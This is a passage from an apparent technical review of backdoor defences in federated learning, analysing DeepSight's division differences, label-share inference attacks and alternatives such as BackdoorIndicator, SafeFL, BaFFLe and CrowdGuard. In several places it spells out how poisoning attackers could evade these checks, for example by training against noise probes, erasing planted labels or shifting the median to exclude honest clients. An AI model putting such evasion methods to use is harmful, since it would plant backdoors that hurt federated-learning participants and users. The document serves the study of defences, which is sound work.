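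Cats and horses are both furry animals with four legs, so some of the 0.22 may be ordinary confusion. The probability for "truck" is better evidence because horses look nothing like trucks. The seven remaining classes shared a probability of 0.14, an average of 0.02 each, and "truck" got more than three times that average. However, these probabilities come from one finished model and are not ratios to a model it started from.

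### Reading label shares from updates

If label shares affect updates this regularly, a server should be able to estimate the shares from an update. Researchers have done so since at least 2019, mostly to warn about privacy, since a hospital's label shares show how common each disease is among its patients. Their results are also the best available test of how much a server can learn about labels from an update.

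*Eavesdrop the Composition Proportion of Training Labels in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who is an ordinary participant and sees only the successive global models. The attacker trains the current global model on examples of one label at a time and compares the resulting changes in the output layer with the change that the whole group produced. On handwritten digits, training on one label raised the weights leading to that label's output by about 3.00 on average and lowered those of other labels by about 0.25. According to the paper's derivation, the rise for one label should balance the falls for the other nine, which would give a ratio of 9 to 1, but the observed ratio was 12 to 1.

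Wang and colleagues had 10 of 100 clients take part in each round. In 92–99% of rounds, depending on the label and dataset, they correctly detected whether a label was present. Their estimates of how many clients held a given label were within one client of the true number in 91–100% of rounds. These results are for the group as a whole, so they do not show that anyone could tell the clients apart.

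Later methods estimate the shares of a single client. *Decaf* (Dai, Zhou and Fu, 2024) first looks for labels that the client does not have. If $d_i = 0$, the formula gives a change in the bias of $-\eta\,\bar p_i$, which is always negative. The method identified missing labels with 100% accuracy. For clients that had every label, the error for each label stayed below 5 percentage points on five image datasets. The method needs a few example images per class, and two can be enough.

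Ma, Gao and colleagues (*Whispers of Data*, 2025) object that the size of the output-layer changes also depends on how much data the client has and how long it trains, which the server usually doesn't know. Their method first estimates the dataset's size by training imitation clients until their gradients match the length of the real client's. It then tracks how accurate the client's model is on each label from round to round, and a separate network turns this record into label shares. The table shows how much of a client's data each method assigned to the wrong label, calculated as half of the total absolute error that Ma and colleagues report.

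| Data | Method of Dai and colleagues | Method of Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, nearly even labels | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| News articles, nearly even labels | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| Digits, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Facial expressions, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 20.7% | 4.9% |

Ma and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that their method significantly outperforms the others on every measure even when labels are nearly even. The big difference is on facial expressions. With seven expressions, the older method's error of 20.7% means it was off by at least 5.9 percentage points on some label. That exceeds the limit Dai and colleagues reported, although some clients in this test may have lacked a label entirely.

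The method Shi and colleagues studied is the closest to the division difference, because it uses only output probabilities. They worked on federated distillation, in which clients share only their models' outputs on a set of public data. The server estimates the share of each label in a client's data by averaging the client's output probabilities over public images from evenly mixed classes. For clients with highly skewed data ($\alpha = 0.1$), the largest error for any label averaged 16 percentage points, compared with 57 for random guesses. Even where the estimates were inaccurate, they put the labels in the right order of frequency.

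The method also worked when the public photos showed different kinds of things from the clients' photos. Its largest error in that case was 13 percentage points, compared with 51 for guessing. So a model's outputs on unfamiliar inputs carry information about its training labels, at least when those inputs are real photos.

Recent work has moved on to graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items. *EC-LDA* (2025) assumes a malicious server, which can alter the model it sends out in order to learn more about the labels. *Fed-Listing* (2026) assumes a server that follows the rules. The server runs imitation federations on its own similar data and trains a network to predict label shares from the last-layer gradients of many rounds.

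These results are strong evidence that updates reveal label shares. But nearly all of these methods need example data, and DeepSight's server has none. Most of them also use the output layer's parameters directly, so they support normalized update energies better than division differences.

### Cases that strain the argument

The three-class examples below are worked out from the derivation and are not measurements of DeepSight. They assume that a client trains for one step and, unless stated otherwise, that the global model gives every class a probability of 1/3 on the inputs.

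First, if the global model gives average probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on a client's data, and the client's labels have exactly these shares, the biases do not change. The weights may still change as the model learns which input goes with which label, but the general shift towards label 1 disappears. Starting from the same global model, a client with perfectly even labels would lower the first bias by 0.467 and raise the other two by 0.233. On an input where the global model outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), the client with balanced data would now have the more unusual ratios, (0.83, 1.67, 1.67).

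The ratio therefore measures how much of the client's data was new to the global model. If a keyboard user types "the" in one of every twenty words and the model already predicts that rate, training on the user's data does not change the bias of "the", however common the word is. But if half the data of the client that trains on "pasta from astoria tastes delicious" is poisoned, "delicious" makes up about a tenth of its labels, far more than any good language model would predict.

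As the model improves, the errors that drive the shift shrink for every client. Suppose the global model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and each of the other two labels 0.01. The client with label shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 then shifts the biases by only (0.014, −0.007, −0.007), or 3% of the shift in the untrained model. The distance between this client and one with shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 falls from 1.07 to 0.03.

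HDBSCAN compares densities, so it would find the same groups if every distance shrank by the same factor. But the random part of an update, such as the effect of the few samples the model happened to get wrong, may not shrink as fast as the rest. In Chen and Vikalo's label-recovery tests, all methods got worse as the model improved. Their method recovered 90% or more of labels on an untrained model, but 80% once the model's accuracy reached 80%. They attribute the decline to vanishing updates, which make the estimates sensitive to noise.

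Word prediction is a milder case. No model can reliably predict the next word, so individual errors stay large throughout training. They cancel out on average only for words that a user types about as often as the model predicts.

A new backdoor is easier to see when the global model is nearly finished training. Suppose half of a malicious client's samples carry a trigger and are labeled class 3, while the global model is 98% sure that they belong to class 1. The other half are normal samples with labels spread evenly across the classes, so their errors cancel out. The biases then shift by (−0.49, −0.005, 0.495). The largest shift is about 35 times the largest from the honest client with skewed labels.

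The malicious client becomes harder to detect once the global model has learned the backdoor. If the model already gives the target label a probability of 0.98 on triggered inputs, the same malicious client shifts the bias of class 3 by only 0.01. This is less than the honest client's 0.014, so the ratios would not mark the malicious client as unusual. A defence that lets the backdoor in during one round may therefore be less likely to detect the same attackers in the next. The malicious client's shift would grow again as honest training weakened the backdoor.

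Clients can also have the same label shares but different inputs. For example, two clients might both have label shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but one has photos taken by day and the other has photos taken by night. Day photos activate only one feature, with a value of 1, and night photos activate only a different one. On an input that resembles a day photo, the first client's shift is twice as large as the second's, because its weight changes add as much to the shift as its bias changes, while the second client's shift comes from the bias alone. The ratios are (2.01, 0.50, 0.50) for the first client and (1.51, 0.75, 0.75) for the second, a distance of 0.62.

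On an input that resembles a night photo, the two sets of ratios swap. If the server's inputs resemble both kinds of photo equally often, the two clients' division differences are identical. If the inputs mostly resemble day photos, the clients look different despite having the same labels. Whether the server groups them together therefore depends on its choice of inputs. Ye and colleagues list identical labels with different features as a separate type of non-IID data, but did not test it because it mainly occurs in another form of federated learning.

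Finally, clients may differ in how much they train. The table covers different shares of label 1 and different total steps, with the remaining labels split evenly between the other two classes.

| Share of label 1 | Total step | Ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.51, 0.75, 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 2.01, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.28, 0.86, 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 | 1.28, 0.86, 0.86 |

Doubling the learning rate changes the first client's ratios by 0.62, while exchanging a fifth of its data for samples with the other two labels changes them by only 0.27. Similar ratios do not prove that two clients have similar data, because the last two rows are identical although one client has 60% of its data in class 1 and the other has 80%.

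Real training doesn't match the table exactly, because the model's predictions change as a client trains and later steps correct smaller errors. When clients made ten passes over their data instead of one, Chen and Vikalo's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 90% and 100%, even though they assumed that the server knew the number of passes and the learning rate. Shi and colleagues, who looked at outputs, instead got better estimates of label shares as the number of local passes rose from two to six, with the KL divergence from the true shares falling from 0.15 to 0.09. Both results make sense, since longer training shifts the outputs further but also makes the simple formula less accurate.

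The optimiser also matters. Momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, carries part of each step into the next, and a setting of 0.9 can make the total step up to ten times as long. One older method in Chen and Vikalo's comparison does not account for momentum. It recovered 82% of labels on house-number data at a setting of 0.1 and 11% at 0.9.

A server can ask all clients to use the same learning rate, optimiser and number of passes. Honest clients would comply, but those with more data would still take more steps per pass, so their models would move further from the global model. Malicious clients can ignore the instructions and choose whatever settings bring their ratios closest to those of honest clients.

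## Whether random inputs are enough, and what can replace them

DeepSight runs its models on noise because the server has no data. Rieger and colleagues give the example of systems that monitor the traffic of household devices and automatically start training a new model when a new kind of data appears, so nobody is there to put together a test set.

They give two reasons why noise should be good enough. First, the server uses only the difference between a local model's output and the global model's, so the outputs themselves don't have to make sense. Second, they say a backdoor raises the target label's probability on all inputs, citing *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018).

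Neither reason requires the noise to set off the backdoor. A trigger can be an entire sequence of network packets, which a random input will practically never reproduce. The server looks only for that general rise. Rieger and colleagues do not report how large the rise is on noise. They test it only indirectly, by checking whether the resulting groups separate malicious clients from honest ones.

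*CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by three of DeepSight's four authors, lists predictions on random data among the limitations of existing defences, on the grounds that such predictions are not meaningful. It offers no experiment to support this and doesn't answer the earlier argument that the predictions needn't be meaningful. There are, however, more specific reasons to doubt that random inputs are enough.

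### What noise does to a classifier

Random images are all very much alike. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photos in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. If the server draws each number uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness of an image has a standard deviation of 0.29/√3072, or about 0.005. Practically all 20,000 inputs then have a brightness between 0.48 and 0.52, while real photos range from night scenes to snowfields. A network that responds mainly to broad shapes and colours would treat the inputs almost as if they were all the same grey square. Its average output probabilities would be very stable, but they would describe its behaviour on effectively a single input.

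Training samples that resemble that point have more influence on how its scores change. Take the three-class client from before, with label shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and a total step of 1. Suppose the noise looks like the client's class 3 samples, which might be pictures of gravel, so that they count ten times as much as the others. The scores on noise then change by (0.17, −0.53, 0.37). The server would measure the largest rise for class 3, even though that class makes up only a tenth of the client's data.

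Another client with the same data would show the same distortion, so the grouping could still work. But if two clients differ only in their pictures of cats and dogs, and the noise resembles neither, that difference affects their outputs on noise only through the biases, and the effect may be small.

A model can also be very sure of itself on noise. If the global model gives class 1 nearly all of the probability, the ratio for class 1 is stuck at about 1, because the probability has no room to rise. The other ratios are then roughly $e^{\delta_i - \delta_1}$, where $\delta_i$ is the change in the score of class $i$. Compare two backdoors in a ten-class model, each of which raises its target label's score by 2:

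- If the target is not class 1, its ratio is 7.39 and the others stay at 1. The client is a distance of 6.39 from one that changed nothing.
- If the target is class 1, its ratio stays at 1 and the other nine fall to 0.14. The distance is only 2.59.

An attacker with a free choice of target label could run the global model on some noise and pick the label it already favours.

The model's confidence depends partly on the range of the noise. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies every raw score by ten. Scores of (1, 0, 0) give class 1 a probability of 0.58, and scores of (10, 0, 0) give it 0.9999. The score changes caused by training also grow tenfold. Two servers could therefore compute quite different ratios from the same pair of models if one drew its noise between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and 10. DeepSight's published algorithm specifies the dimensions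 of the random input matrix but not the distribution.

Batch normalization, a standard component of image networks, can also distort the comparison. It subtracts the average from each internal signal and divides by the standard deviation. After training, a model takes both numbers from running averages collected during training, which differ a little between clients. Suppose a signal's average is 5 in both models, but its standard deviation is 1 in the global model and 0.8 in the client's. On a real photo where the signal is 6, the global model's layer outputs 1 and the client's outputs 1.25. On noise where the signal is 10, they output 5 and 6.25. The gap is five times as wide on the noise, and it may reflect what the client's photos look like more than how the client labelled them. DeepSight's word predictor avoids this problem because it has no batch normalization layers.

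For a keyboard model, the server has to build random inputs out of random words, because the model accepts only numbers that stand for words. If the server draws them evenly from a vocabulary of 50,000, "the" appears no more often than a botanical term, and the resulting text is unlike anything a person would type. The four words of the trigger "pasta from astoria tastes" would appear in a given position with a probability of about $1.6 \times 10^{-19}$. Over three seeds of 20,000 inputs, the server can expect about one input that ends in "tastes". If the ratio for "delicious" were 900 on that input, it would add 0.045 to the division difference for its seed. Drawing words according to their frequency in public text would be an easy improvement that requires no private data.

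Independently generated random network packets form a sequence that no device would produce, so a model trained to flag unusual traffic would treat all of it as unusual. This might even help the server detect backdoored clients, since malware traffic is also unusual and the backdoor trains the model to accept it.

An attacker can also train against the probe. A malicious client could add random inputs to its training set and penalise any change in the model's output on them. This would probably weaken the backdoor only slightly, because noise is so far from both normal inputs and triggers. Rieger and colleagues tested a similar attack, in which malicious clients imitated the division differences of honest ones. The attack evaded the division-difference check, but the rest of DeepSight still detected the attackers. Choosing a new secret seed each round would not protect the server much if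 one batch of noise looks like the next.

### Unrelated images

*BackdoorIndicator*, by Li and Dai, comes closest to testing noise, though it uses inputs from outside the model's usual range in a different way. The method is based on an experiment in which they trained an image recogniser with one backdoor and then stopped. That backdoor faded quickly on its own, but lasted much longer if they then trained in a second one with a different trigger and the same target label. This is probably because both triggers teach the model to assign odd-looking pictures to the same class. Li and Dai caution that the effect may not hold for every pair of backdoors.

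The server exploits the effect by planting something like a harmless backdoor of its own:

1. It collects 800 images of things the model is not supposed to recognise and gives each a random label from the model's own classes.
2. Before each round, it trains the global model on these images for 200 steps, with a penalty for moving the parameters too far.
3. It sends the altered model to the clients, who train as usual.
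4. For each label, it measures the share of images to which a returned model still gives the planted label. If the highest of these shares is above 95%, it rejects the client.

Honest training should make the model forget the planted labels, while training on a backdoor should preserve the planted labels that match the target label. The server compares each client only with a fixed threshold, so it doesn't need outputs from the global model or other clients.

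Li and Dai tried four sources for the 800 images. They tested them on CIFAR-10 with highly skewed labels ($\alpha = 0.2$) and attacks that lasted 100 rounds, and averaged the results over five runs.

| Source of the images | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, photos of other objects | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| A collection of 300,000 assorted images | 95.8% | 19.0% |
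| EMNIST, handwritten characters | 93.0% | 32.3% |
| Random noise | 90.0% | 41.3% |

With random noise as input, the server can catch attackers, but in a round with nine honest clients it would also exclude almost four of them, compared with two when it used photos. The researchers still conclude that random noise is enough.

The results suggest that a model's behaviour on noise carries some information about backdoors, but less than its behaviour on real images. They are not a direct test of DeepSight, which runs models on noise but never trains them on it.

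The experiment also supports the worry about batch normalization. After the server trained the model on noise, accuracy on ordinary photos was 69.6% with the normalization averages collected from noise and 85.2% once the server restored the old averages. When the server used CIFAR-100 photos instead of noise, restoring the averages made little difference (84.3% before and 84.8% after). Noise must therefore produce very different internal signals from photos.

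Even with photos, the method rejects about a fifth of honest updates. One likely cause is label skew. If a client's data is mostly truck images, its model may label anything unfamiliar a truck. That would preserve all the planted "truck" labels, and a single label above the threshold is enough for rejection. Using 100 images instead of 800 raised the rejection rate for honest updates to 53%.

The new assumption is that attackers will not remove the planted labels. Li and Dai point out that a malicious client could first train on clean data to erase them and then add the backdoor. A higher learning rate also makes the model forget them sooner. In tests with mild skew ($\alpha = 0.9$), raising the malicious client's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.055 increased the attack success rate from 10% to 56%, even though the server still rejected 90% of malicious updates.

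### Data reconstructed from earlier models

A server with no images can try to make some that are better than noise. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeFL, a defence in which the server does this using the early history of the global model. If the model moved from one set of parameters to another over 15 rounds, training on some small dataset should move it along the same path, and the server searches for such a dataset.

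For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the local models into clusters by their parameters, averages only the largest cluster, and keeps a copy of every global model. It then creates 100 artificial samples with labels and improves them step by step:

1. It picks a stored model at random and trains it on the artificial samples for 15 steps.
2. It measures how far the result is from the global model stored 15 rounds later.
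3. It adjusts the samples and their labels to reduce this distance.

The server repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the dataset. The finished samples don't have to resemble any client's data. From then on, the server calculates each local model's loss on these samples every round. One version of the defence rejects clients whose loss is above the median. The other groups the losses into clusters and keeps only the clients in the largest cluster.

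Both versions compare a client with the other clients and reduce its behaviour to one number. They assume that malicious models have unusual losses, and the median version assumes that those losses are higher. These assumptions are plausible for attacks meant to ruin the model, but less obvious for backdoors, because a good backdoor does not change the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs, which the artificial samples stand in for.

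The median version's reported accuracies also seem too high. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that it labels half of the clients suspicious in every round. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious, it must therefore reject at least 20 honest ones, so it can classify at most 80% of clients correctly. With no attack, the maximum is 50%. But they report accuracies of 89–100% under four kinds of attack and 92–99% without one. Unless many clients had the same loss, the experiments must have used a different rule from the one described.

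The method also depends on the early rounds, when the server has no artificial data yet and chooses which models to average by assuming that honest models form the largest cluster. This assumption can again exclude honest clients with unusual data. If it does, the artificial samples will not represent their data.

### A few clean examples

Other methods assume that the server has a small set of real examples. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) started with 20 photos and altered them until the clients' models disagreed. The technique comes from software testing, where engineers look for inputs that produce different results in two programs that should behave alike.

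The server handles the photos of each class as a batch:

1. It runs every local model on the batch and averages each model's output probabilities.
2. It compresses these averages to two numbers per model and sorts the models into two groups.
3. It changes the pixels slightly in whatever direction moves the centres of the two groups further apart.
4. After 20 such changes, it gives each model in the smaller group a score equal to the distance between the centres. Models in the larger group get a score based on how spread out that group is.

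The server averages each model's scores over the classes and excludes outliers. It compares the clients' models only with each other, not with the global model. Because the method needs only outputs, it could work even if the server cannot read the local models' parameters, as long as it can run the models.

In tests with 10 clients per round and mild label skew, Kim and colleagues detected every malicious update and wrongly excluded about 5–7% of honest ones. The choice of photos made only a modest difference. The method excluded 8.9% of honest updates when all 20 photos came from a single class and 4.4% when they came from ten.

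One of their plots is also some evidence for DeepSight's central claim, that a backdoored model gives the target label an unusually high average probability even on noise. The malicious model did this on the altered photos, although none of them carried the trigger. The evidence is fairly weak, because the plot shows a single round, the server had adjusted the photos to bring out disagreements, and the attacker had scaled up the update tenfold.

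The outlier rule can miss attackers who make up a third or more of the clients. Suppose the same clients form the smaller group for every class, they make up a fraction $f$ of all clients, and their scores exceed the median by $d$. The rule divides $d$ by a measure of typical deviation, which here equals $f d$, and excludes the clients if the result is above 3. The result is $1/f$, so they are excluded only if $f < 1/3$. In a round of ten, the rule would exclude three attackers (3.33) but accept four (2.5). The experiments included at most three attackers, but the stated assumption is only that most clients are honest.

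Inputs designed to make models disagree will also reveal disagreements between honest clients. Kim and colleagues speculate that poisoning causes a more fundamental difference than ordinary variation in data does. If they are wrong, altering the photos would magnify the quirks of an honest client with unusual data as effectively as it exposes an attacker.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* also assumes a small clean test set but leaves the examples unaltered. The server runs each local model on several examples from every class. For every pair of examples, it calculates the cosine between the model's two outputs, which is close to 1 if the outputs are similar. This produces a table for each client showing which inputs its model treats alike. The server then measures how well the clients' tables correlate, removes clients whose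 tables differ too much from those of their nearest neighbours, and repeats this until it finds no more such clients.

A backdoor could affect such a table by pulling the model's outputs towards one label, which makes its outputs for different inputs more alike. Suppose an honest two-class model outputs (0.9, 0.1) on a cat and (0.1, 0.9) on a dog. The cosine between the two outputs is 0.22. If a backdoor with the target label "dog" shifts them to (0.6, 0.4) and (0.05, 0.95), the cosine rises to 0.60.

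The table leaves out which label the outputs moved towards. A model that labelled every cat a dog and every dog a cat would have the same table as a correct one. Comparing tables by correlation discards more information, because adding the same amount to every cosine doesn't change the correlation. The server can therefore detect a backdoor only if it changes the cosines of some pairs of examples more than others. Backdoors seem to do this often in practice, as the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97.6% over 30 attack set-ups.

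### The clients' own data

The people with the most suitable test data are the clients, so a server can send models to them and ask for a verdict. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, do this with the finished average. In each round, ten randomly chosen clients receive the new global model together with about 20 earlier ones that previous validators accepted. Each client does the following:

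1. It runs the models on its own labelled data.
2. For every class, it records the share of its samples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get the label of that class.
3. It subtracts these error rates for each pair of successive models, which for ten classes gives 20 numbers per step.
4. It checks whether the latest step is an outlier among the earlier ones, and votes against the new model if it is.

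If five of the ten object, the server discards the new model and returns to the previous one. BaFFLe compares each global model with its predecessors, so it can detect an attack but can't tell who was responsible, but the server never needs to see an individual client's update.

On CIFAR-10 with mild skew, client votes missed no attacks and raised false alarms in 2–3% of cases. When the server ran the same check alone with 1–10% of the data, its false-alarm rate was 11–19%. The experiments also tested an attacker who had tuned the backdoored model to pass the check on the attacker's own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three set-ups, while the server and clients together missed none. An attacker cannot easily tune a model to pass the check on other clients' private data.

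Rieger and colleagues object that validators can notice a backdoor only if they have samples with the trigger or if the attack damages normal performance, and that a careful attacker would avoid both. Andreina and colleagues made sure that no validator had backdoor samples, and the votes still worked. But they tested only attacks in which one client replaced the global model, which probably has more side effects than a gradual attack. In their tests on handwritten characters, the backdoor made the model mislabel a whole class, which any validator with samples of that class could notice.

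BaFFLe also needs a history of good models, so it cannot start at once. In the early-attack test, it started after about 500 rounds. The history must also be long enough. On the handwritten characters, BaFFLe missed every attack with 10 earlier models and none with 20. Validators can also be malicious, and honest ones with unsuitable data may vote wrongly too. If half of the honest validators can be wrong, the scheme tolerates three malicious validators out of ten.

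FLShield, another defence that relies on validation by clients, measures how much the loss for each class, rather than the error, has changed since the previous global model. A difference in loss is the negative logarithm of a probability ratio, so FLShield uses much the same quantity as the division difference, but only for the correct class of each sample, and on real data. Losses also change earlier than error counts. If the correct label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 but the error rate stays the same.

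CrowdGuard asks clients to judge individual local models and looks inside them. The reasoning of Rieger, Krauß and colleagues is that an attacker can keep a model's answers to normal inputs unchanged, but has to change some of its hidden layers to make room for the backdoor. Each validating client runs the global model and every local model on its own data and records the output of every layer. It then processes these records in several steps:

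1. For each sample and layer, it measures the distance between a local model's output and the global model's, once as a straight line and once as an angle.
2. It divides this by the corresponding distance for its own local model, which it trusts.
3. It subtracts 1 and squares the result, keeping the sign.
4. It averages the values separately for each label.

Squaring makes large deviations stand out. Suppose the validator's own model is 0.20 from the global model at some layer, and two other models are 0.22 and 0.50 away. The ratios are 1.1 and 2.5, and subtracting 1 and squaring gives 0.01 and 2.25. If the validator's own model hardly changed, the very small denominator would inflate all the values, as with the division difference.

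The validator then reduces all the values for each model to a single number and runs statistical tests on how these numbers scatter around their median. If all the models are benign, the scatter above and below the median should look the same. If it doesn't, the validator splits the models into two clusters, marks the smaller one as malicious, and tests the rest again. To combine the verdicts, the server splits the validators into two clusters, discards the smaller one, and takes a majority vote among the rest. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues report perfect detection in many settings, including some with label skew.

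Sending everyone's models to everyone else would let curious clients extract information about each other's data. CrowdGuard therefore runs the check inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into. Every client needs suitable hardware for this, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones. The check is reasonably quick, averaging 29.5 seconds for 20 models. The sealed environment keeps the models secret, but a malicious client can still cast a dishonest vote by supplying it with false data.

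| Method | What it compares | Reference | Source of inputs | Main new assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight's division differences | Output probabilities | Global model | Noise from the server | Noise reveals what a client trained on |
| BackdoorIndicator | Accuracy on planted labels | Fixed threshold | Unrelated images | Attackers do not erase the planted labels |
| SafeFL | Loss | Other clients | Artificial samples | The early global models are clean |
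| Differential testing | Average output probabilities | Other clients | Altered real photos | Attackers differ more than honest clients do |
| Representational dissimilarity | Similarity of outputs to different inputs | Other clients | Clean test set | The test set suits all clients |
| BaFFLe | Errors per class | Earlier global models | Clients | Enough validators are honest and have suitable data |
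| FLShield | Loss per class | Previous global model | Clients | Validators are honest and have suitable data |
| CrowdGuard | Outputs of all layers | Global model, scaled by the validator's own | Clients | Trusted hardware and an honest majority |

A server could also keep the division difference and change only its inputs. The formula needs no labels, so any collection of public photos or sentences would do, a much weaker requirement than a clean test set. Shi and colleagues' results with unfamiliar photos suggest that this would work for images. Photos also vary far more than noise. If the server picked a new selection after the clients had submitted their models, an attacker would find it harder to prepare for the inputs. Suitable inputs would be easy to find for a keyboard or a photo app, because public examples are plentiful. They would be harder to find for household devices, where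 the server may not know in advance what normal traffic looks like.

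## How a group of similar clients is judged to be backdoored

After grouping clients with similar data, the server needs a way to tell whether a group is malicious before excluding it.

Many defences judge a group by its size, as *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) does. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) also uses results from past rounds. It gives each client a score that rises when the client lands in the most trusted group and falls when it lands in the least trusted one. It then ranks groups by combining their size and average score. Both rules put a small group of honest clients with unusual data at a disadvantage.

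In DeepSight, the server estimates how varied each client's training labels were. Rieger and colleagues assume that a backdoor works only if a few labels dominate the malicious client's data, and that honest clients have many labels in similar amounts.

### The attacker's trade-off

Rieger and colleagues argue that no poisoned-data rate works well for the attacker. A high rate produces a strong backdoor, but the target label then dominates the training data and leaves traces in the update. If the attacker lowers the rate so that the labels look ordinary, the backdoor becomes so weak that clipping and averaging suppress it. They estimate that an attacker needs a rate of at least 20% if the server clips updates.

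Averaging weakens the malicious clients' effect on the global model. Suppose 25 of 100 clients are malicious, and on inputs with the trigger the global model's raw score for the correct label is 4 higher than its score for the target label. Each attacker shifts this gap by 5 in its own model, just enough to make that model choose the target label. If the 75 honest updates leave the gap unchanged, averaging reduces the shift to about 1.25, and the global model still chooses the correct label. To change the global model's answer in a single round, each malicious model would have to shift the gap by more than 16.

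The argument is weaker against attackers who act over several rounds. If they repeated the shift of 1.25 every round and honest training undid none of it, the gap would shrink to 2.75, then 1.5, then 0.25, and the answer would reverse in the fourth round.

In tests by Dao and colleagues, clipping, which limits the length of updates, did much less against a prolonged attack than against a one-round attack. In the prolonged attack, the attackers controlled 10% of the clients, poisoned 20 of every 64 training samples and continued for 300 rounds. On CIFAR-10, with a fixed pixel pattern as the trigger, this attack reached a success rate of 58.2% under plain averaging and 48.9% with clipping. Against a one-round attack with scaled updates, clipping reduced the success rate from 99.4% to zero. These tests used a preset limit, and DeepSight's may be tighter.

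An attacker can also look for a trigger that needs little training. One attack in the benchmark, IBA, trains a generator to produce triggers that already work well on the current global model. IBA reached a success rate of up to 60% before any client had trained on poisoned data, probably because its triggers imitated features that the model already associated with the target class. A backdoor that needs less training also needs fewer poisoned samples, so there is less reason to expect concentrated labels.

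Nguyen and colleagues described the trade-off before DeepSight but did not rely on it completely. They accept that a filter can miss malicious updates that resemble honest ones in both direction and length, so they also add random noise to the global model to counter what remains of a backdoor. DeepSight adds no noise, which keeps the model more accurate but leaves only clipping and averaging to counter attackers that the filter misses.

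### Measuring how concentrated the labels are

The server estimates the concentration of labels from the output layer, where each class has its own neuron with one bias and $H$ weights. Training on a label changes that label's neuron more than the others. For each class $i$, the server adds up the absolute changes between the global model and the local model:

$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_{h=1}^{H} |\Delta w_{i,h}|$$

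This is the class's update energy. The normalized update energy is its share of the total after squaring, where $P$ is the number of classes:

$$C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{P} E_j^2}$$

Squaring makes the largest changes stand out. Energies of 3, 1 and 1 become shares of 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09.

The server then counts the classes whose share exceeds a threshold $\xi$, which depends on the client's own largest share:

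$$\xi = \max\left(0.01, \tfrac{1}{P}\right)\cdot \max_j C_j$$

The result is the client's number of threshold exceedings. Because the energies are squared, a class counts only if its energy is more than $\sqrt{\max(0.01, 1/P)}$ times the client's largest. This cutoff is 10% of the largest energy for a model with 100 or more classes, 32% for one with ten, and 71% for one with two.

Finally, the server computes the median count over all clients and uses half of it as the threshold for flagging clients. Rieger and colleagues write that clients with counts below this threshold are flagged, but their algorithm also flags those with counts equal to it, which can change the outcome when a model has few classes.

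A toy image model with ten classes illustrates how the count works. The untrained global model gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each class of image activates its own feature with a value of 1, and images with a trigger activate a separate feature. Each client takes one training step with a learning rate of 1.

| Client's data | Energy of each main label | Energy of each other label | Threshold exceedings |
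|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, even labels | 0.18 | 0.18 | 10 |
| Honest, 80% one label | 1.44 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 50% poisoned, one target label | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 20% poisoned, one target label | 0.50 | 0.18 | 10 |
| 50% poisoned, two target labels | 0.54 | 0.19 | 10 |

If most clients have even labels, the median is 10 and the server flags counts of 5 or less. The server would catch the attacker with a poisoned-data rate of 50% but miss the one with a rate of 20%. In this model, the threshold between missing and catching an attacker is a rate of 25%. Real counts change less abruptly because the remaining labels don't all have the same energy.

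The count also depends on how far training has progressed. Once the global model classifies normal images well, training on them hardly changes it, and nearly all the energy comes from the triggered images. Suppose the attacker labels cars in front of a striped background as birds, as in one of Rieger and colleagues' experiments. Training then lowers the output for "car" about as much as it raises the output for "bird", so the malicious client's count is about 2.

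The factor of 0.01 balances missed attackers against false alarms. With a lower factor, more classes pass the threshold, which mainly raises the counts of malicious clients because most of an honest client's classes pass anyway. The server then misses more attackers. Raising the factor lowers honest clients' counts and causes more false alarms. In a test on device traffic, a factor above 0.05 lowered the median so much that malicious clients also began to go undetected.

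With an honest majority, the median always lies within the range of honest values. Rieger and colleagues conclude that attackers cannot manipulate it, but attackers can still move it within that range. Suppose six honest clients have counts of 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 and 90, and there are five attackers. If the attackers' counts are all 2, the median is 20 and the server flags only the attackers. If the attackers train on very varied data and reach counts of 100, the median is 90 and the server flags the honest clients with counts of 20, 30 and 40. The attackers would probably have to give up their backdoor for that round, but they could shut out honest clients.

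### Grouping the clients

A client whose count is near the cut-off is easy to misjudge, so the server also considers the flags of similar clients. It uses the division differences in this step.

All the grouping uses HDBSCAN. The documentation of hdbscan, the software library that Rieger and colleagues used, explains the algorithm in steps that amount to the following:

1. For each client, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is large for isolated clients.
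2. If two clients are closer together than the larger of their two values, raise the distance between them to that value. This pushes isolated clients away from everyone else.
3. Start with all clients linked, then gradually lower a limit and cut every link longer than the limit, so that the clients separate into smaller and smaller groups.
4. If fewer clients than a chosen minimum split off, treat them as stragglers and not as a new group.
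5. Keep the groups that last longest as the limit falls. Clients outside these groups stay ungrouped.

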